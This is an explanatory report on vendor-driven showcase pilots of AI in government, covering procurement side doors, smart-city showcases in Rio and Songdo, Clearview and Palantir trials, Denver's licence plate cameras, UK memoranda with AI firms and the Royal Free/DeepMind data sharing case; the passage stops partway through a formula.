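# Vendor-driven showcase pilots and the safety review of public sector AI

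## What a showcase pilot is and why vendors and governments want one

A pilot is a trial of a system in real conditions, limited in scale or time, before a decision on full use. A showcase pilot is one that an official or the company that makes the system, the vendor, starts largely so that other people will see it. The vendor is looking for customers, and the official wants credit as an innovator. Governments have long run pilots of bus lanes, benefit rules and tax forms, but many of the systems they now try out use artificial intelligence (AI), and vendors often propose these trials. A vendor may offer a trial free or for a token price, or hold a press conference about it. The trial then influences what the government buys, which data it shares and what it accepts as evidence that the system works.

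A pilot comes after a proof of concept and is larger, though people often confuse the two. In a proof of concept, engineers show that a system can do a task, usually on sample data and away from the public. For example, a housing office might test whether a program can sort 200 old letters from tenants by topic. If the office then lets the program sort one district's incoming mail for three months, it is running a pilot. Success with the old letters is weak evidence about the live mail, because a mistake on an old letter can't make a tenant miss a repair.

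Motive is harder to judge, because honest trials get press releases too and people usually learn something even from a trial staged for publicity. The paperwork is a better guide. Officials who want a trial to inform a decision write down a question beforehand (does the program sort letters at least as accurately as the clerks?), a numerical measure of success, an end date, and the name of the person who will decide, based on the result, whether to continue. Without the question and the measure, almost any outcome can pass for success. If the date and the name are missing, the system tends to stay in use because nobody has the job of stopping it. One omission may be carelessness, but if all four are missing, the trial was probably run for the sake of the announcement.

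### The ordinary path of a public purchase

Governments mostly buy AI from companies through public procurement, the legal process by which public bodies buy goods and services. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities, five of which could not build AI themselves. Competitive tenders in these cities, in which several vendors bid against published requirements, tended to follow six steps.

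A department first works out what it needs. It then issues a solicitation, most often a "request for proposals", which describes what it wants and invites detailed answers from vendors. Next, it evaluates the proposals. In one city, ten employees scored each proposal from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan, then met to choose three vendors for a live demonstration. The department then makes the award, in some cities only after a council vote, and signs a contract with the winner that sets the price and period. The contract may include an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover the other's losses from stated causes, such as a lawsuit over bias. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor found that its contract entitled it to five support phone calls. Finally, the department checks that the vendor delivers. Departments often skip several of these steps for cheap and free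 tools.

A safety review assesses whether a system may cause harm. It should begin before the contract is signed and continue afterward. Testers run the system on cases like the buyer's own, including difficult ones, and count the errors. Privacy staff trace what data the system takes in, where the data goes and who may reuse it. Before the system is used, someone also writes an impact assessment, which describes whom the system may affect and how the buyer will limit the harm. Three of the seven cities that Johnson and colleagues studied had set up a separate AI review along these lines, and some cities added public reporting and regular monitoring for high-risk systems. In many cities, though, the only check was the ordinary software review, which covers security, ease of use and compatibility with existing systems. Reviewers there did not typically check whether the system could do what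 the vendor said, because they could usually assume this with conventional software.

### What each side gains

The most valuable thing a vendor gets from a pilot may be the ability to tell the next buyer that a city already uses its system. Salespeople call such a city a reference customer. Public bodies are cautious and look to their peers, so a well-known first customer can be worth more than the fee the vendor gave up. The vendor also gets real users, who ask for things no tester thought of, and sometimes gets their data. An IT director told Johnson and colleagues about a city employee who had used a free transcription tool that lacked a proper system of consent. This risked giving residents' information or confidential government business to a vendor that could then use it to improve its models.

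A pilot also gives the vendor a head start on the contract. By the end of the trial, the staff know the vendor's product and technicians have connected it to the office's systems, so a rival has to persuade the office to start again. This is the beginning of lock-in, in which the costs of leaving a vendor outweigh the gain.

Officials have their own, mostly respectable, reasons for wanting a pilot. Pilots can be cheap, and one city in the same study paid five dollars to try generative AI. A trial is also faster than a tender. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk "expensive failures" without smarter AI procurement, new report warns*, a release about a buying guide based on interviews and workshops with more than 50 practitioners and experts, criticizes approval processes that delay even low-risk projects. In the same release, Kaye Sklar, one of the guide's writers, says public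 agencies are "under pressure to 'get into AI'". An official under that pressure can announce a pilot within weeks and have something to show before the budget round or the election.

The vendor and the official both want the announcement, and with a bad result the vendor could lose its reference customer and the official could lose the credit. The residents who would benefit most from an honest finding have no say in the pilot's terms. The pilot can therefore be poorly measured even if everyone acts in good faith.

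### Two early showcases: Rio de Janeiro and Songdo

The pattern is older than chatbots. Around 2010, technology companies were selling the "smart city", in which sensors, networks and software help to run urban services. Their best-known showcases included an operations centre in Rio de Janeiro and a new district in Songdo, South Korea. (A later one, Sidewalk Toronto, ended in 2020 when Google's parent company, Alphabet, withdrew.) Neither Rio nor Songdo was a pilot in the strict sense, since nobody planned a small trial followed by a decision. They are useful examples because they show the incentives at work and because researchers have since studied them.

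In April 2010, floods and landslides killed more than 200 people in the state of Rio de Janeiro. The city's mayor, Eduardo Paes, enlisted IBM to help create a centre to coordinate the response to such emergencies; New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) called it the mayor's "brainchild". Four days before it opened that December, IBM (2010) promised a weather model that would predict heavy rain up to 48 hours ahead, and described the centre as the first in the world to integrate every stage of managing a crisis. The same press release, issued before the centre had handled a storm, announced that IBM's chief executive and the mayor would host a forum in Rio the following November, where IBM would show the centre.

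The forum went as planned, and IBM (2011) used it to reveal a new alert system for the centre and reported that 30 city agencies now shared information there. In *Smarter Cities Rio*, an analyst at the market research firm Forrester wrote that the series of events had moved "from blueprints to proof points", and described mayors from across Latin America comparing their projects. Rio later served IBM as a reference customer. The National Academies' *Livable Cities of the Future* (2014) uses it as the example of a smarter city when describing IBM's Intelligent Operations Center, a packaged product, and mentions sports stadiums as another promising market.

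By 2013 Rio's control room had 400 staff working in shifts and 900 cameras, according to the World Bank's *Watching Over Rio de Janeiro* (2013). The closest independent study is *The maintenance of urban circulation*, for which Luque-Ayala and Marvin visited the centre and interviewed people involved in it in April and May 2014. They found that agencies that had worked apart now coordinated, sitting in one room and meeting three times a day for 15 minutes. When forecasters expected hours of rain that April, the centre declared a state of alert. But the daily work was mostly watching traffic. The centre did not cover the sewers, a notorious problem in Rio, or the new cable cars in some of the favelas, the city's poor hillside settlements. The designers had put an open balcony with 14 desks for journalists directly above the control room, and Brazil's largest television network broadcast from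 there every weekday morning. Luque-Ayala and Marvin write that the bird's-eye pictures created an "illusion of total control".

The terms on which companies took part in Rio's smart-city projects before the 2016 Olympics are hard to establish. City officials told Gaffney and Robertson, who studied the projects, that Samsung had donated screens and hardware in exchange for tax breaks. A Samsung official told them that the company had no relationship with the city at all, although its name was on the video wall.

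*Beyond the Control Room*, by Cabral, Ramos and Carvalho, judges Rio more harshly, calling it a "textbook example" of the limits of smart-city development. It also notes that a city can declare itself smart under one definition or another without producing any measurable outcome. The second point seems more important. The centre may well have saved lives, but to know, someone would have had to choose a measure in 2010, such as the time between a landslide and the arrival of help, and record it before the screens were installed.

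The vendor's promise in Songdo was more specific, so it is easier to trace what came of it. A joint venture between an American developer and a Korean builder constructed the district under a public authority, on land reclaimed from the sea at Incheon, near Seoul. In July 2011 Cisco (2011), a network equipment maker, announced that it would invest $47 million in a company selling smart services to residents. It expected more than 10,000 of its TelePresence video-calling units in the district within seven years, and planned a "Global Showcase" in one of the towers. *Delivering Next-Generation Citizen Services* (Carter, Rojas and Sahni, 2011), a Cisco-sponsored study published a month earlier, described a unit in every home, as ordinary as a dishwasher.

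*Who built Songdo, the “world’s first smart city?”* (2024) draws on interviews from 2008 to 2021. One of its writers was a senior manager on the project until 2012, so the account is independent of Cisco but not of the development. It begins before Cisco's arrival, with a Korean technology firm, LG CNS, and a plan for a "ubiquitous city" that people at the developer understood as a marketing concept. The developer meant to include the cost of the smart services in apartment prices. When the government capped those prices, the developer had to offer the services as paid extras instead, and a manager recalled a survey in which fewer than 1% of potential buyers were willing to pay. The developer cancelled most of the services, keeping good wiring, a parking system and security, which left Songdo not much smarter than other new Korean developments.

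Cisco joined the project when the developer needed a new marketing idea. It installed TelePresence and showed Songdo to prospective customers from around the world, but failed to sell the system widely elsewhere. According to the same study, the most lasting thing Cisco left in the district is a showroom. The cancelled services might have been poor value anyway, since smartphones soon offered many of them nationwide.

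None of this makes Songdo a failed city. *Songdo City* (Jung, 2024), published by an institute that promotes new cities, calls it arguably the most successful smart city in the world, though its population was nearing 200,000 and the goal had been 500,000 by 2020. People probably moved there for the housing and parks, with the technology helping to advertise them.

### The case for pilots

Songdo's trouble is also an argument for piloting. In the Cisco-funded study, Carter and colleagues asked whether residents of smaller Indian and Chinese cities would pay for video calling as a service, and advised local governments to use pilots to find out which services were viable. A trial in one Songdo tower, with real prices, would have shown whether residents there would pay, at the cost of a few dozen units.

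The argument is stronger for AI because its harms are hard to foresee on paper. They depend on who uses a system, what they ask of it and what they do with the answer, and no specification contains that information. In an ordinary purchase, the buyer may discover these harms too late. The cities that Johnson and colleagues studied had to sign contracts before they could use paywalled systems, and often did not renegotiate those contracts. Three employees saw the harm only once the system was running, and regretted the terms they had agreed to. A pilot lets the buyer see the system at work while there is still time to walk away or ask for better terms.

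The saving can be large, and a little arithmetic shows what it depends on. Suppose a government will buy a national system for a cost *C* unless something stops it, and the system has a probability *p* of working. A pilot costs *k* and has a probability *q* of exposing a system that does not work and so stopping the purchase. If the pilot never condemns a good system, the expected saving is

*q* × (1 − *p*) × *C* − *k*.

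If a national system costs £100 million and has a 70% chance of working, a £1 million pilot that catches four in five failures has an expected net saving of £23 million. That figure excludes the harm a failed national system would do to the people who rely on it. The pilot also exposes far fewer people to any fault.

Whether a pilot is worth running depends on *q*, the probability that it finds the fault and that someone acts on the finding. If the minister has already promised the national launch, *q* is close to zero however careful the testers are, and the pilot costs money for almost no benefit. The value of *q* is also close to zero if the vendor picks the users and the questions, because the fault never comes up. It takes little effort to set a written question for the pilot to answer, a numerical threshold, a decision date and a named person to decide, and these help keep *q* high.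 A pilot that has them can be worth running even if the vendor proposed it for the publicity.

The Open Contracting Partnership concludes from Australia's case that agencies should start with small, low-risk pilots and scale up once they have experience. Chile's national digital agency built a closed "sandbox" where it checks vendors' claims before full deployment.

The sums at stake are growing quickly. According to the Open Contracting Partnership's *Is your government ready to buy AI?*, the UK awarded 521 public contracts for AI in 2025, worth £1.17 billion, or about £2.2 million each, which was twice its spending the year before. US federal agencies committed $5.6 billion to AI projects between 2022 and 2024. Trials that vendors provide for free add nothing to either total.

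## How a pilot gets into government without a competition

A free trial does not appear in spending figures, and it often avoids the checks on purchases because those checks mostly begin when somebody proposes to spend public money. The tender, the lawyers' negotiation and the council vote all depend on a price. If the price is low enough, or nobody calls the deal a purchase, a public body can start using a system without any of them.

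The most detailed study of how this happens is by Johnson and colleagues, who interviewed people working mainly in cities' IT, innovation and procurement offices. In interviews of 60 to 90 minutes between December 2023 and June 2024, they asked how a purchase of AI would go in each person's city, then compared the answers with the cities' handbooks and contract templates. They concluded that AI usually reaches these cities by some path other than a tender. They did not count the systems, so "usually" rests on the impressions of well-placed insiders, and they found their interviewees through personal contacts, which tilted the sample towards large cities. Their conclusion matches what practitioners told Open Contracting Partnership, the publisher of the buying guide. Its *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI* lists the "side doors" as free pilots, grants, features built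 into existing tools, and academic partnerships.

### Small purchases, borrowed contracts and software updates

A cost threshold is the contract value below which a public body may buy without a tender or a vote. In the seven cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, employees could spend up to a limit at their own discretion with a government payment card. An employee who buys this way skips the comparison with rival products and usually the negotiation. Every city had standard software terms that require a vendor, for example, to meet minimum security standards or give the city ownership of the data it collects. Some had added clauses from the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments, that oblige a vendor to fix AI failures and let the city audit the system. An employee who signs up online accepts the vendor's terms instead of the city's. One IT director said that his department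 could barely see what other departments bought below a five-figure sum, and tended to find out afterwards.

Purchases below the procurement threshold can be made without competition and still be disclosed. In October 2025 a British public body signed a one-year contract, worth £104,000 before tax, for access to AI models through the American company OpenRouter. The notice, published two weeks later on the government's procurement website, Find a Tender (2025), lists the procedure as "Below threshold - without competition".

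A city can also join a contract that another government has already negotiated, which officials call piggybacking. The first government may have run a proper tender, and a town with two lawyers may get better terms this way than it could alone. But the joining city often accepts the terms unchanged, without adding its own clauses on AI, and it may never ask whether a system chosen for one purpose suits another. For example, one city might hold a tender for a chatbot to answer questions about parking permits, and another might then use it for questions about housing benefit, where a wrong answer does far more damage. Neither city would have tested it for that use.

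When a vendor adds AI to software that a city already uses, nobody in the city has to decide anything. The contract is already in force, the bill may not change, and the feature arrives with an update. The city skips the entire purchase process, including the first step, in which a department works out what it needs. Johnson, Silva and Heidari (2025), in *Want Accountable AI in Government?*, write that vendors increasingly add AI this way without telling the public or even city staff. Six interviewees in the main study described struggling to switch off AI features in software their cities depended on. Another city stopped paying for Zoom, the video-meeting service, because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. Threatening to cancel is much less realistic when the software runs the city's payroll.

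### Trial accounts for individual police officers

Free trials can let employees start using a product without going through their boss. Clearview AI, a New York company, sells a facial recognition tool that compares a photograph with billions of images the company copied from websites without permission. Between summer 2019 and February 2020, almost anyone with a police or government email address could open an account, and most trials allowed 30 days of unlimited searches. The company emailed officers, promising "no strings attached" and encouraging them to try the tool on friends and family. Office software firms such as Slack and Dropbox sell in much the same way, in that individual workers come to like the product and then press their departments to pay for it.

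BuzzFeed News obtained a record of Clearview searches up to February 2020 and contacted every public body in it. Employees of 1,803 bodies, from big-city police forces to a few schools, appeared to have run almost 340,000 searches. The record came from an anonymous source, Clearview would neither confirm nor dispute it, and most of the bodies never replied, but 337 confirmed that their staff had tried or used the tool. Officials at 34 bodies said they had found employees using it without approval, and 69 bodies first denied any use and then discovered some. A police captain in Chula Vista, California, was certain that officers there could not sign up for such a tool on their own, but a more thorough search showed him that several had done so in 2019 and had used it to investigate threats against schools.

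These officers used the tool without anyone in charge knowing, skipping a check so basic that procurement rules hardly mention it. Nobody can write an impact assessment for a tool they have not heard of. Even an outright ban may not stop this. Alameda, California, banned facial recognition in December 2019, but police officers there kept using Clearview until at least February 2020 without city officials knowing.

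The use of trial accounts is hard to reconstruct afterwards. *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward* (2021), by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, describes an investigation of the national police force, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The RCMP began using Clearview's facial recognition tool in October 2019, with two paid licences and 17 free trial accounts. In January 2020 it told the Office that it was not using the tool, but corrected this after somebody stole Clearview's client list. It then reported 78 uses, while Clearview's logs showed 521 searches, so about 85% of the searches were unexplained. The RCMP had promised to carry out a privacy assessment before using facial recognition. Eight months after the first searches, it had completed only the checklist that shows whether an assessment is necessary.

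The RCMP defended itself by saying it had relied on Clearview's assurance that the images were publicly available. The regulator had already found that Clearview collected them unlawfully, and it concluded that the force broke Canada's Privacy Act by using them. The force disagreed, but accepted the recommendations and set up a unit to vet new technologies. According to Biometric Update, a trade news site, police and other organizations across Canada had opened 48 Clearview accounts, and officers acting on their own had opened a significant number of these. Clearview had signed only one contract in the jurisdictions that took part in the inquiry.

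Some free trials helped police judge the product. The police chief of Wilson's Mills, North Carolina, used his own photos to search for two people whose identities he already knew. He got no matches and concluded that the advertisement had overstated the product. Police in Leawood, Kansas, ran 50 searches and decided not to buy. But an officer searching for a stranger in a live case doesn't know the right answer in advance, as the chief did, and a false match could send police to the wrong person's home. After March 2020, Clearview tightened the trials by requiring a superior's approval and an administrator to monitor use. Utah's legislature went further in 2021, passing a bill that bars state agencies from accepting free trials from companies of this kind.

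### Palantir's gift to New Orleans

Clearview's trials began with junior staff, but the mayor of New Orleans, Mitch Landrieu, personally signed the agreement that brought Palantir's software into the city. Palantir is a data-analysis company that grew on contracts with the US military and intelligence services. From February 2012 it let New Orleans use its software free, as philanthropy, when the city had one of the highest murder rates in the country. James Carville, a prominent Democratic strategist and paid adviser to Palantir, made the introduction and later called the project entirely his own idea. Few people outside the mayor's office and the police knew of the project until February 2018, when Type Investigations (2018) and the news site *The Verge* made it public.

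The police used the software for social network analysis, which looks for people at risk by tracing their connections to others. An analyst could enter a nickname, a phone number or part of a licence plate. The software would link it to police records, jail phone calls, social media posts and the cards that officers filled in when they questioned people, whether or not they arrested them. Officers completed more than 70,000 of those cards in 2011 and 2012 alone. Starting from every shooting victim from 2011 to 2013, analysts listed about 3,900 people whose connections put them at high risk of involvement in gun violence. The police used such lists to choose people for a programme that warned them of prosecution and offered help with training and work.

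Donated software needs no tender and no line in the budget. The missing budget line probably mattered more in New Orleans, because Palantir's police software can cost millions of dollars a year and council members would have had a fair chance of noticing the expense. The council's president, Jason Williams, said that nobody on the council would have known about the project, because it was not part of the council's budget or oversight. Two University of Cincinnati researchers who had helped to design a police database of gang members learned only from reporters that the software drew on it. Several defence lawyers said they had never seen Palantir's analysis among the evidence that prosecutors must disclose.

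Johnson, Silva and Heidari write that the gift let the city avoid a council debate and vote. A paid deal might also have gone through without a vote, because New Orleans has a strong mayor and its council has no power to approve police contracts. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, blames the combination of the gift and the mayor's powers. A purchase would at least have left a record in the accounts that a council member or journalist could find.

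The project was not completely secret, since Carville praised it on a California radio station in 2014 and Palantir mentioned it in a report on its charitable work. But the reporters found no public presentation in which the company discussed forecasts for individuals in detail. In 2016 a police analyst asked for help in giving people numerical risk scores, and a civil liberties engineer at Palantir advised against it in writing, because an opaque score would lend the police's judgement a "veneer of quantitative certainty". The advice was good, and the city should have had someone of its own responsible for giving it.

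Meanwhile, Palantir was using the gift as a showcase. In 2014 a Palantir marketing executive, seeking a $3 million sale, wrote to the Chicago police about the company's "proven outcomes" in reducing murders in New Orleans. Murders there had fallen for a time, but Nicholas Corsaro, one of the Cincinnati researchers, evaluated the wider anti-violence programme and found no statistically significant drop in the targeted neighbourhoods that coincided with its start. Chicago did not buy. New Orleans had extended its own agreement three times, but two weeks after the investigation appeared, the mayor's office announced that it would not extend it again.

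### Denver and the $500,000 line

Denver's council must approve any city contract that reaches $500,000, a power the New Orleans council lacked. It still did not have the final word on cameras from Flock Safety, a company that makes AI licence plate readers. The cameras photograph every passing car and compare its plate with police databases. If the plate belongs to a stolen or wanted vehicle, the police receive an alert within about 15 seconds. According to Government Technology's *Denver Mayor Extends City’s Use of Flock License Plate Readers*, the city installed 111 of the cameras at 70 intersections in 2024 for an eight-month pilot.

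Early in 2025 the mayor, Mike Johnston, proposed a two-year extension. Residents objected, mainly because they feared that federal immigration agents would get the data. The mayor's office eventually asked the council to reject the proposal, which it did unanimously in May. The cameras stayed up, and over the summer the mayor's office signed a new contract with Flock that ran until October. It was for just under $500,000, small enough not to need a council vote. The next extension, of five months, was free and so needed no vote either. CBS News' *Some on the Denver City Council upset* reported that the mayor's office called these five months a "pilot period", although the city had already run a pilot.

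The threshold evidently applied to each contract separately, so the mayor could get around the refusal of a two-year deal by signing shorter ones. Councilwoman Sarah Parady called the renewal a "backdoor deal", according to Axios' *Public outrage grows against Johnston over Flock contract renewal*, and more than 250 people came to a town hall, many of them to demand that the cameras be removed. The mayor's side credited the cameras with 352 arrests and the recovery of 250 stolen vehicles, though it's unclear how many of those arrests the police would have made anyway. It also said that immigration agents had never used Denver's data.

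The dispute did improve the terms. Under the October extension, Flock would owe $100,000 each time it shared Denver's data with a federal agency. Police could search only for certain crimes, none related to immigration or abortion. To get access, outside police forces would have to promise not to pass the data on for immigration enforcement. The city could have asked for these terms before the pilot, when it could still have rejected Flock without having to take down any cameras.

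Flock's cameras came down on the last day of March 2026, at least ten months after the council had voted against them, which was longer than the pilot itself had lasted. That evening the council voted seven to six to replace them with 50 cameras from Axon, a police equipment company, according to The Denver Gazette's *Denver Council narrowly approves deal with Axon*. The one-year contract cost $150,000, far below the threshold, but the mayor's office had promised in October to bring the next contract to the council. Several members still objected to voting before the city had an ordinance to govern such cameras, and the ACLU pointed out that members had received the contract only five days before a committee voted on it. By then Denver had used licence plate cameras for about two years, and the council had not yet set general rules for them.

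### Memoranda of understanding

A memorandum of understanding is a signed statement of what two parties hope to do together, usually without legal force. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed a series of them with AI companies in 2025. In February, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) set out plans for the department and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to explore how AI could help people find government information and services online, and to continue joint research on AI risks with the government's AI Security Institute. In July, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) named justice, defence and education technology as possible areas of work, and raised the possibility of OpenAI taking part in the government's "AI Growth Zones".

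The promises are mostly to "explore", "identify" and "collaborate", often after a "may", and neither side could sue the other for doing nothing. Under the same closing terms in both documents, the memorandum is voluntary, has no legal force, and does not affect later procurement decisions. Both leave prices, security requirements, safety tests and liability to a contract that may never be signed.

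The December agreement, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), is more precise. Google DeepMind undertakes to give British scientists priority access to its research models, and the AI Security Institute priority access to its most advanced ones. It will also explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for departments and try to build a version of Gemini around England's national curriculum. The memorandum runs for 36 months. Taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in any competition for public contracts, so the department had evidently considered how the agreement might look to a losing bidder. Neither side takes on a financial commitment, and they may not process personal data between them without a separate agreement.

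DSIT has continued to sign memoranda of understanding with AI companies. Its *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities*, with a Canadian developer, includes defence among its subjects. It has others with ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, and Synthesia, which makes AI video presenters. The Next Web's *The UK just signed an AI deal with ElevenLabs* also lists the chipmaker Nvidia among the government's partners, and notes that none of the agreements includes a commitment to buy. The Australian Government (2026) also published a memorandum with Anthropic on 1 April.

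A memorandum breaks no procurement rule because nobody buys anything. But the government skips the stage in which it works out what it needs before hearing from any one vendor. How much this matters depends on what follows. In Britain, one project that went from a memorandum to a pilot was an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website.

In March 2025, a month after the Anthropic memorandum, DSIT invited firms with their own large language models to discuss an AI assistant for GOV.UK. It warned consultancies and companies that integrate other firms' AI that the first tenders would be relevant to them only if they joined another bidder. DSIT published the formal notice, *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), on 18 August, with bids due by 12 September. The winner would work unpaid for 12 months on a pilot with a "clear pathway to production deployment", according to the trade association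 techUK, and paid contracts for supporting work would probably follow. DSIT chose Anthropic, which says the project builds on the memorandum.

There was a public competition, which makes this the most open of the routes described here. But the field was narrow, because few companies have their own advanced model and can afford to give a government a year's work. None of these documents suggests that the memorandum swayed the choice. By the company's account, though, Anthropic and the department had been working since February on how to bring AI into public services, and a bidder without such an arrangement would have known less about what the department wanted. A department could remove most of that advantage by publishing what it learned from its partner with the tender.

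### Why price is a poor guide to risk

Officials have a good reason for cost thresholds. A tender takes up staff time however small the contract, while the money that competition saves grows with the price. If a tender costs the buyer *F* in staff time and competition lowers the price by a fraction *s*, then holding one for a contract worth *V* pays for itself only when

*s* × *V* > *F*.

If a tender costs £10,000 (*F*) and saves 10% of the contract price (*s*), it breaks even on a £100,000 contract. A tender for a £2,000 subscription would save £200, for a net loss of £9,800. Without thresholds, public bodies would spend much of their time on tenders for minor purchases. City employees told Johnson and colleagues that full tenders were slow and cumbersome, and if every free tool had to go through one, staff would probably stop reporting free tools.

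But this is an argument about money. A procurement director in the same study said that thresholds also exist to "triage risk", with the most expensive projects treated as the riskiest, but nothing in the formula supports that. The harm a system can do depends on how many people it affects, how sensitive their data is, how often the system errs and what officials do with its output. For many goods, price is a rough guide to some of this, because a city that spends more on buses carries more passengers. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so a vendor can cover a whole city for the price of one licence, or for free. The vendor also sets the price, so it can choose whether a project falls above or below the threshold. Denver's cameras took about two million pictures a month, by Parady's count, including during the five months that cost the city nothing. Token prices have the same effect,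 such as the dollar that US federal agencies paid for chatbots or the pound with which Palantir's work for the National Health Service began.

Most cheap tools are probably harmless, and few people can review AI. It therefore makes sense to use price to decide whether a tool needs a tender, and some other criterion to decide whether it needs a safety review. The three cities with a separate AI review have moved in this direction. An employee who wants an AI tool fills in a form or opens a ticket, and trained IT staff look at what the tool does and whom it could affect. This can bring free and donated tools to the reviewers' attention, which a tender would never do. Reviewers pass low-risk tools quickly ("you'll be on your way tomorrow", one said), which leaves them time for the few systems that could deprive someone of a benefit or their liberty.

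The cities were in their first year of these reviews when the researchers visited, so it was too early to tell whether the reviews prevent harm. One weakness was already clear, which is that reviewers can assess only what they hear about. In one city, all purchases pass through a central online system, and staff were fairly confident of catching any AI, but such systems were uncommon. One employee believed that their city had never bought anything involving AI, while colleagues knew that it had.

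The other weakness is that some reviewers have no authority to reject a product. In one city where the council had made the review compulsory, a vendor refused to give basic information about its model's performance, saying it was proprietary, and the head of IT rejected the product. Where reviewers lacked that power, many purchases went ahead even though the vendors had not met the city's standards.

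## Who controls the data a pilot collects

A city can switch off a pilot system it regrets, but it can't easily recover data the vendor has already copied. Data terms therefore matter from the first day of a trial, when officials are least likely to have settled them.

### What a data agreement has to settle

Suppose a vendor supplies the letter-sorting program that the housing office is piloting. The tenants' letters contain names and addresses, and some mention debts, illnesses or violent partners. The office and the vendor need to agree on six points before the vendor sees any of the letters.

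The office needs a legal basis, a rule of law that allows it to use the letters in this way. Consent is the best-known basis, but public bodies more often rely on their duty to provide a service, since a tenant who needs a repair is not really free to refuse. Ontario is stricter. *Sidewalk Labs' Proposal* (2019), a letter from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario about a smart-city plan, explains that a municipality may collect personal information only if a statute expressly authorizes it, if the information is used for law enforcement, or if the municipality needs it to run a lawful activity. If none of these applies, the municipality may not collect the information even with the resident's consent.

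The two sides must also establish who is the data controller. In European and UK law, the controller is the body that decides why and how to use personal data and is responsible for that use. A vendor that only follows the office's instructions is a processor, and most of the legal duties stay with the office. These roles depend more on what each side does than on the label in the contract. *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017) cites the UK regulator's example of a car rental firm that hires a tracking company to help recover its cars. The rental firm sets the overall purpose, but the tracking company is more than a processor because it uses its own secret methods to decide what data to collect and how to analyse it.

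The contract should state a purpose narrow enough for an auditor to check, such as "sorting repair letters by topic". "Improving housing services" is too broad because almost any use would fit it. A separate term should specify whether the vendor may reuse the letters, for example to train its models or to build a product to sell to other housing offices. Without that term, the vendor may read a broad purpose as permission.

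The remaining terms set how long the vendor may keep the letters and what it must return or delete when the trial ends. Both depend on the reuse term, because if the vendor has trained a model on the letters, deleting the files does not remove what the model learned from them.

### Why pilots leave the terms until later

Free trials tend to bypass the lawyers and the standard contract clauses that would settle who controls the data. Officials who run a trial to find out what a system is good for also struggle to state its purpose in advance, so they write a broad one.

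Engineers want realistic records months before the public launch, to build and test the system, but officials tend to think the rules begin to apply at launch. The legal basis for the finished service may not cover this testing, because a test doesn't yet help the people whose records it uses. A hospital trust in London learned this after handing over the records of 1.6 million patients.

### Streams at the Royal Free

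In July 2015 clinicians at the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs several public hospitals, approached DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought the year before. They wanted software to help detect acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that contributes to an estimated 40,000 deaths a year in the UK. DeepMind built a phone app, Streams, that ran patients' blood tests through a formula the health service had published for all hospitals. If a result was worrying, the app alerted a nurse or doctor and showed the patient's earlier results.

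The clinical case was good and the app was simple, but the agreement governing the data covered much more than the app. Google's British subsidiary signed the eight-page document at the end of September 2015. Powles and Hodson found that, besides kidney alerts, it allowed DeepMind to build tools for diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems", and described a platform that would offer "analytics as a service" to hospitals. It did not rule out AI, and it did not require the records to be kept apart from Google's other data. DeepMind publicly promised never to link the records to Google accounts, but the contract did not require this.

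The data covered every admission, discharge and transfer at the trust's hospitals for more than five years, along with blood tests and diagnoses, including some unrelated to kidney disease, such as broken bones. The trust didn't tell the patients.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | Royal Free clinicians approach DeepMind |
| End of September 2015 | The trust and Google's UK company sign the data agreement |
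| 8 October 2015 | Work begins on a privacy impact assessment, according to Powles and Hodson |
| 18 November 2015 | Patient records start to flow to DeepMind's servers |
| December 2015 | Live tests of Streams begin |
| February 2016 | DeepMind announces the project without mentioning the scale of the data |
| April 2016 | *New Scientist* reveals the scale |
| November 2016 | The trust and DeepMind sign new contracts |
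| January 2017 | The Royal Free introduces Streams on its wards |
| July 2017 | The regulator finds that the trust broke the law |

A privacy impact assessment is useful only if its findings can still change the project, and accounts differ on when the trust did this one. The head of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, wrote in the blog post *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case* that the trust carried it out only after DeepMind had the data. Powles and Hodson put its start about six weeks before the data moved. Both could be true if the trust began in October and finished after the data moved. On either account, the contract came before the assessment. Powles and Hodson add that the assessment ignored both the historical records and the patients who would never have the relevant blood test.

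Before the transfer, the only outside requirement the two sides completed was a self-assessment form on computer security, which about 1,500 other organizations had used. A health service agency reviewed DeepMind's answers in December, after the data had moved. The form covered the security of the servers but not whether DeepMind should have had the records at all.

### Why a test was not care

The Royal Free relied on "implied consent for direct care" to share its records with DeepMind. The law infers a patient's consent when the people sharing information are both treating that patient, so a surgeon in a British hospital can pass notes to a nurse without asking the patient to sign a form each time.

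In a letter to the ICO, *The Royal Free Hospital's sharing of data with Google DeepMind* (2016), Fiona Caldicott, who advised on the confidentiality of health records as National Data Guardian, rejected the claim that direct care was the legal basis for sharing the data. The trust had told her that it was still testing a prototype on a small scale, and she reasoned that the claim failed because no clinician had yet used Streams to care for anyone. Any pilot faces this problem, because the benefit that will justify the finished system does not yet exist during the test.

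Powles and Hodson doubt that the argument would work even for the finished app. The trust said that kidney injury affects more than one in six of its inpatients, so up to five-sixths might never need DeepMind's help. That comparison is a little unfair, because an alert system has to watch everyone who has the blood test to find the one in six. But the records also included people who had never had the test and others who had left the hospital years before or had died. Hodson had broken the story as a journalist. DeepMind's staff and advisers published a rebuttal of Powles and Hodson's article, but regulators reached conclusions similar to theirs about the testing phase.

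The trust's best defence was safety. It took a "safety-first approach", according to a statement by Royal Free London, and tested on real data to check that the app showed patient information accurately. Invented records do tend to lack the oddities of real ones. But a test needs far fewer than 1.6 million. Suppose that a software fault garbles a fraction *p* of records. The chance that a random sample of *n* records contains at least one garbled record is

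1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*,

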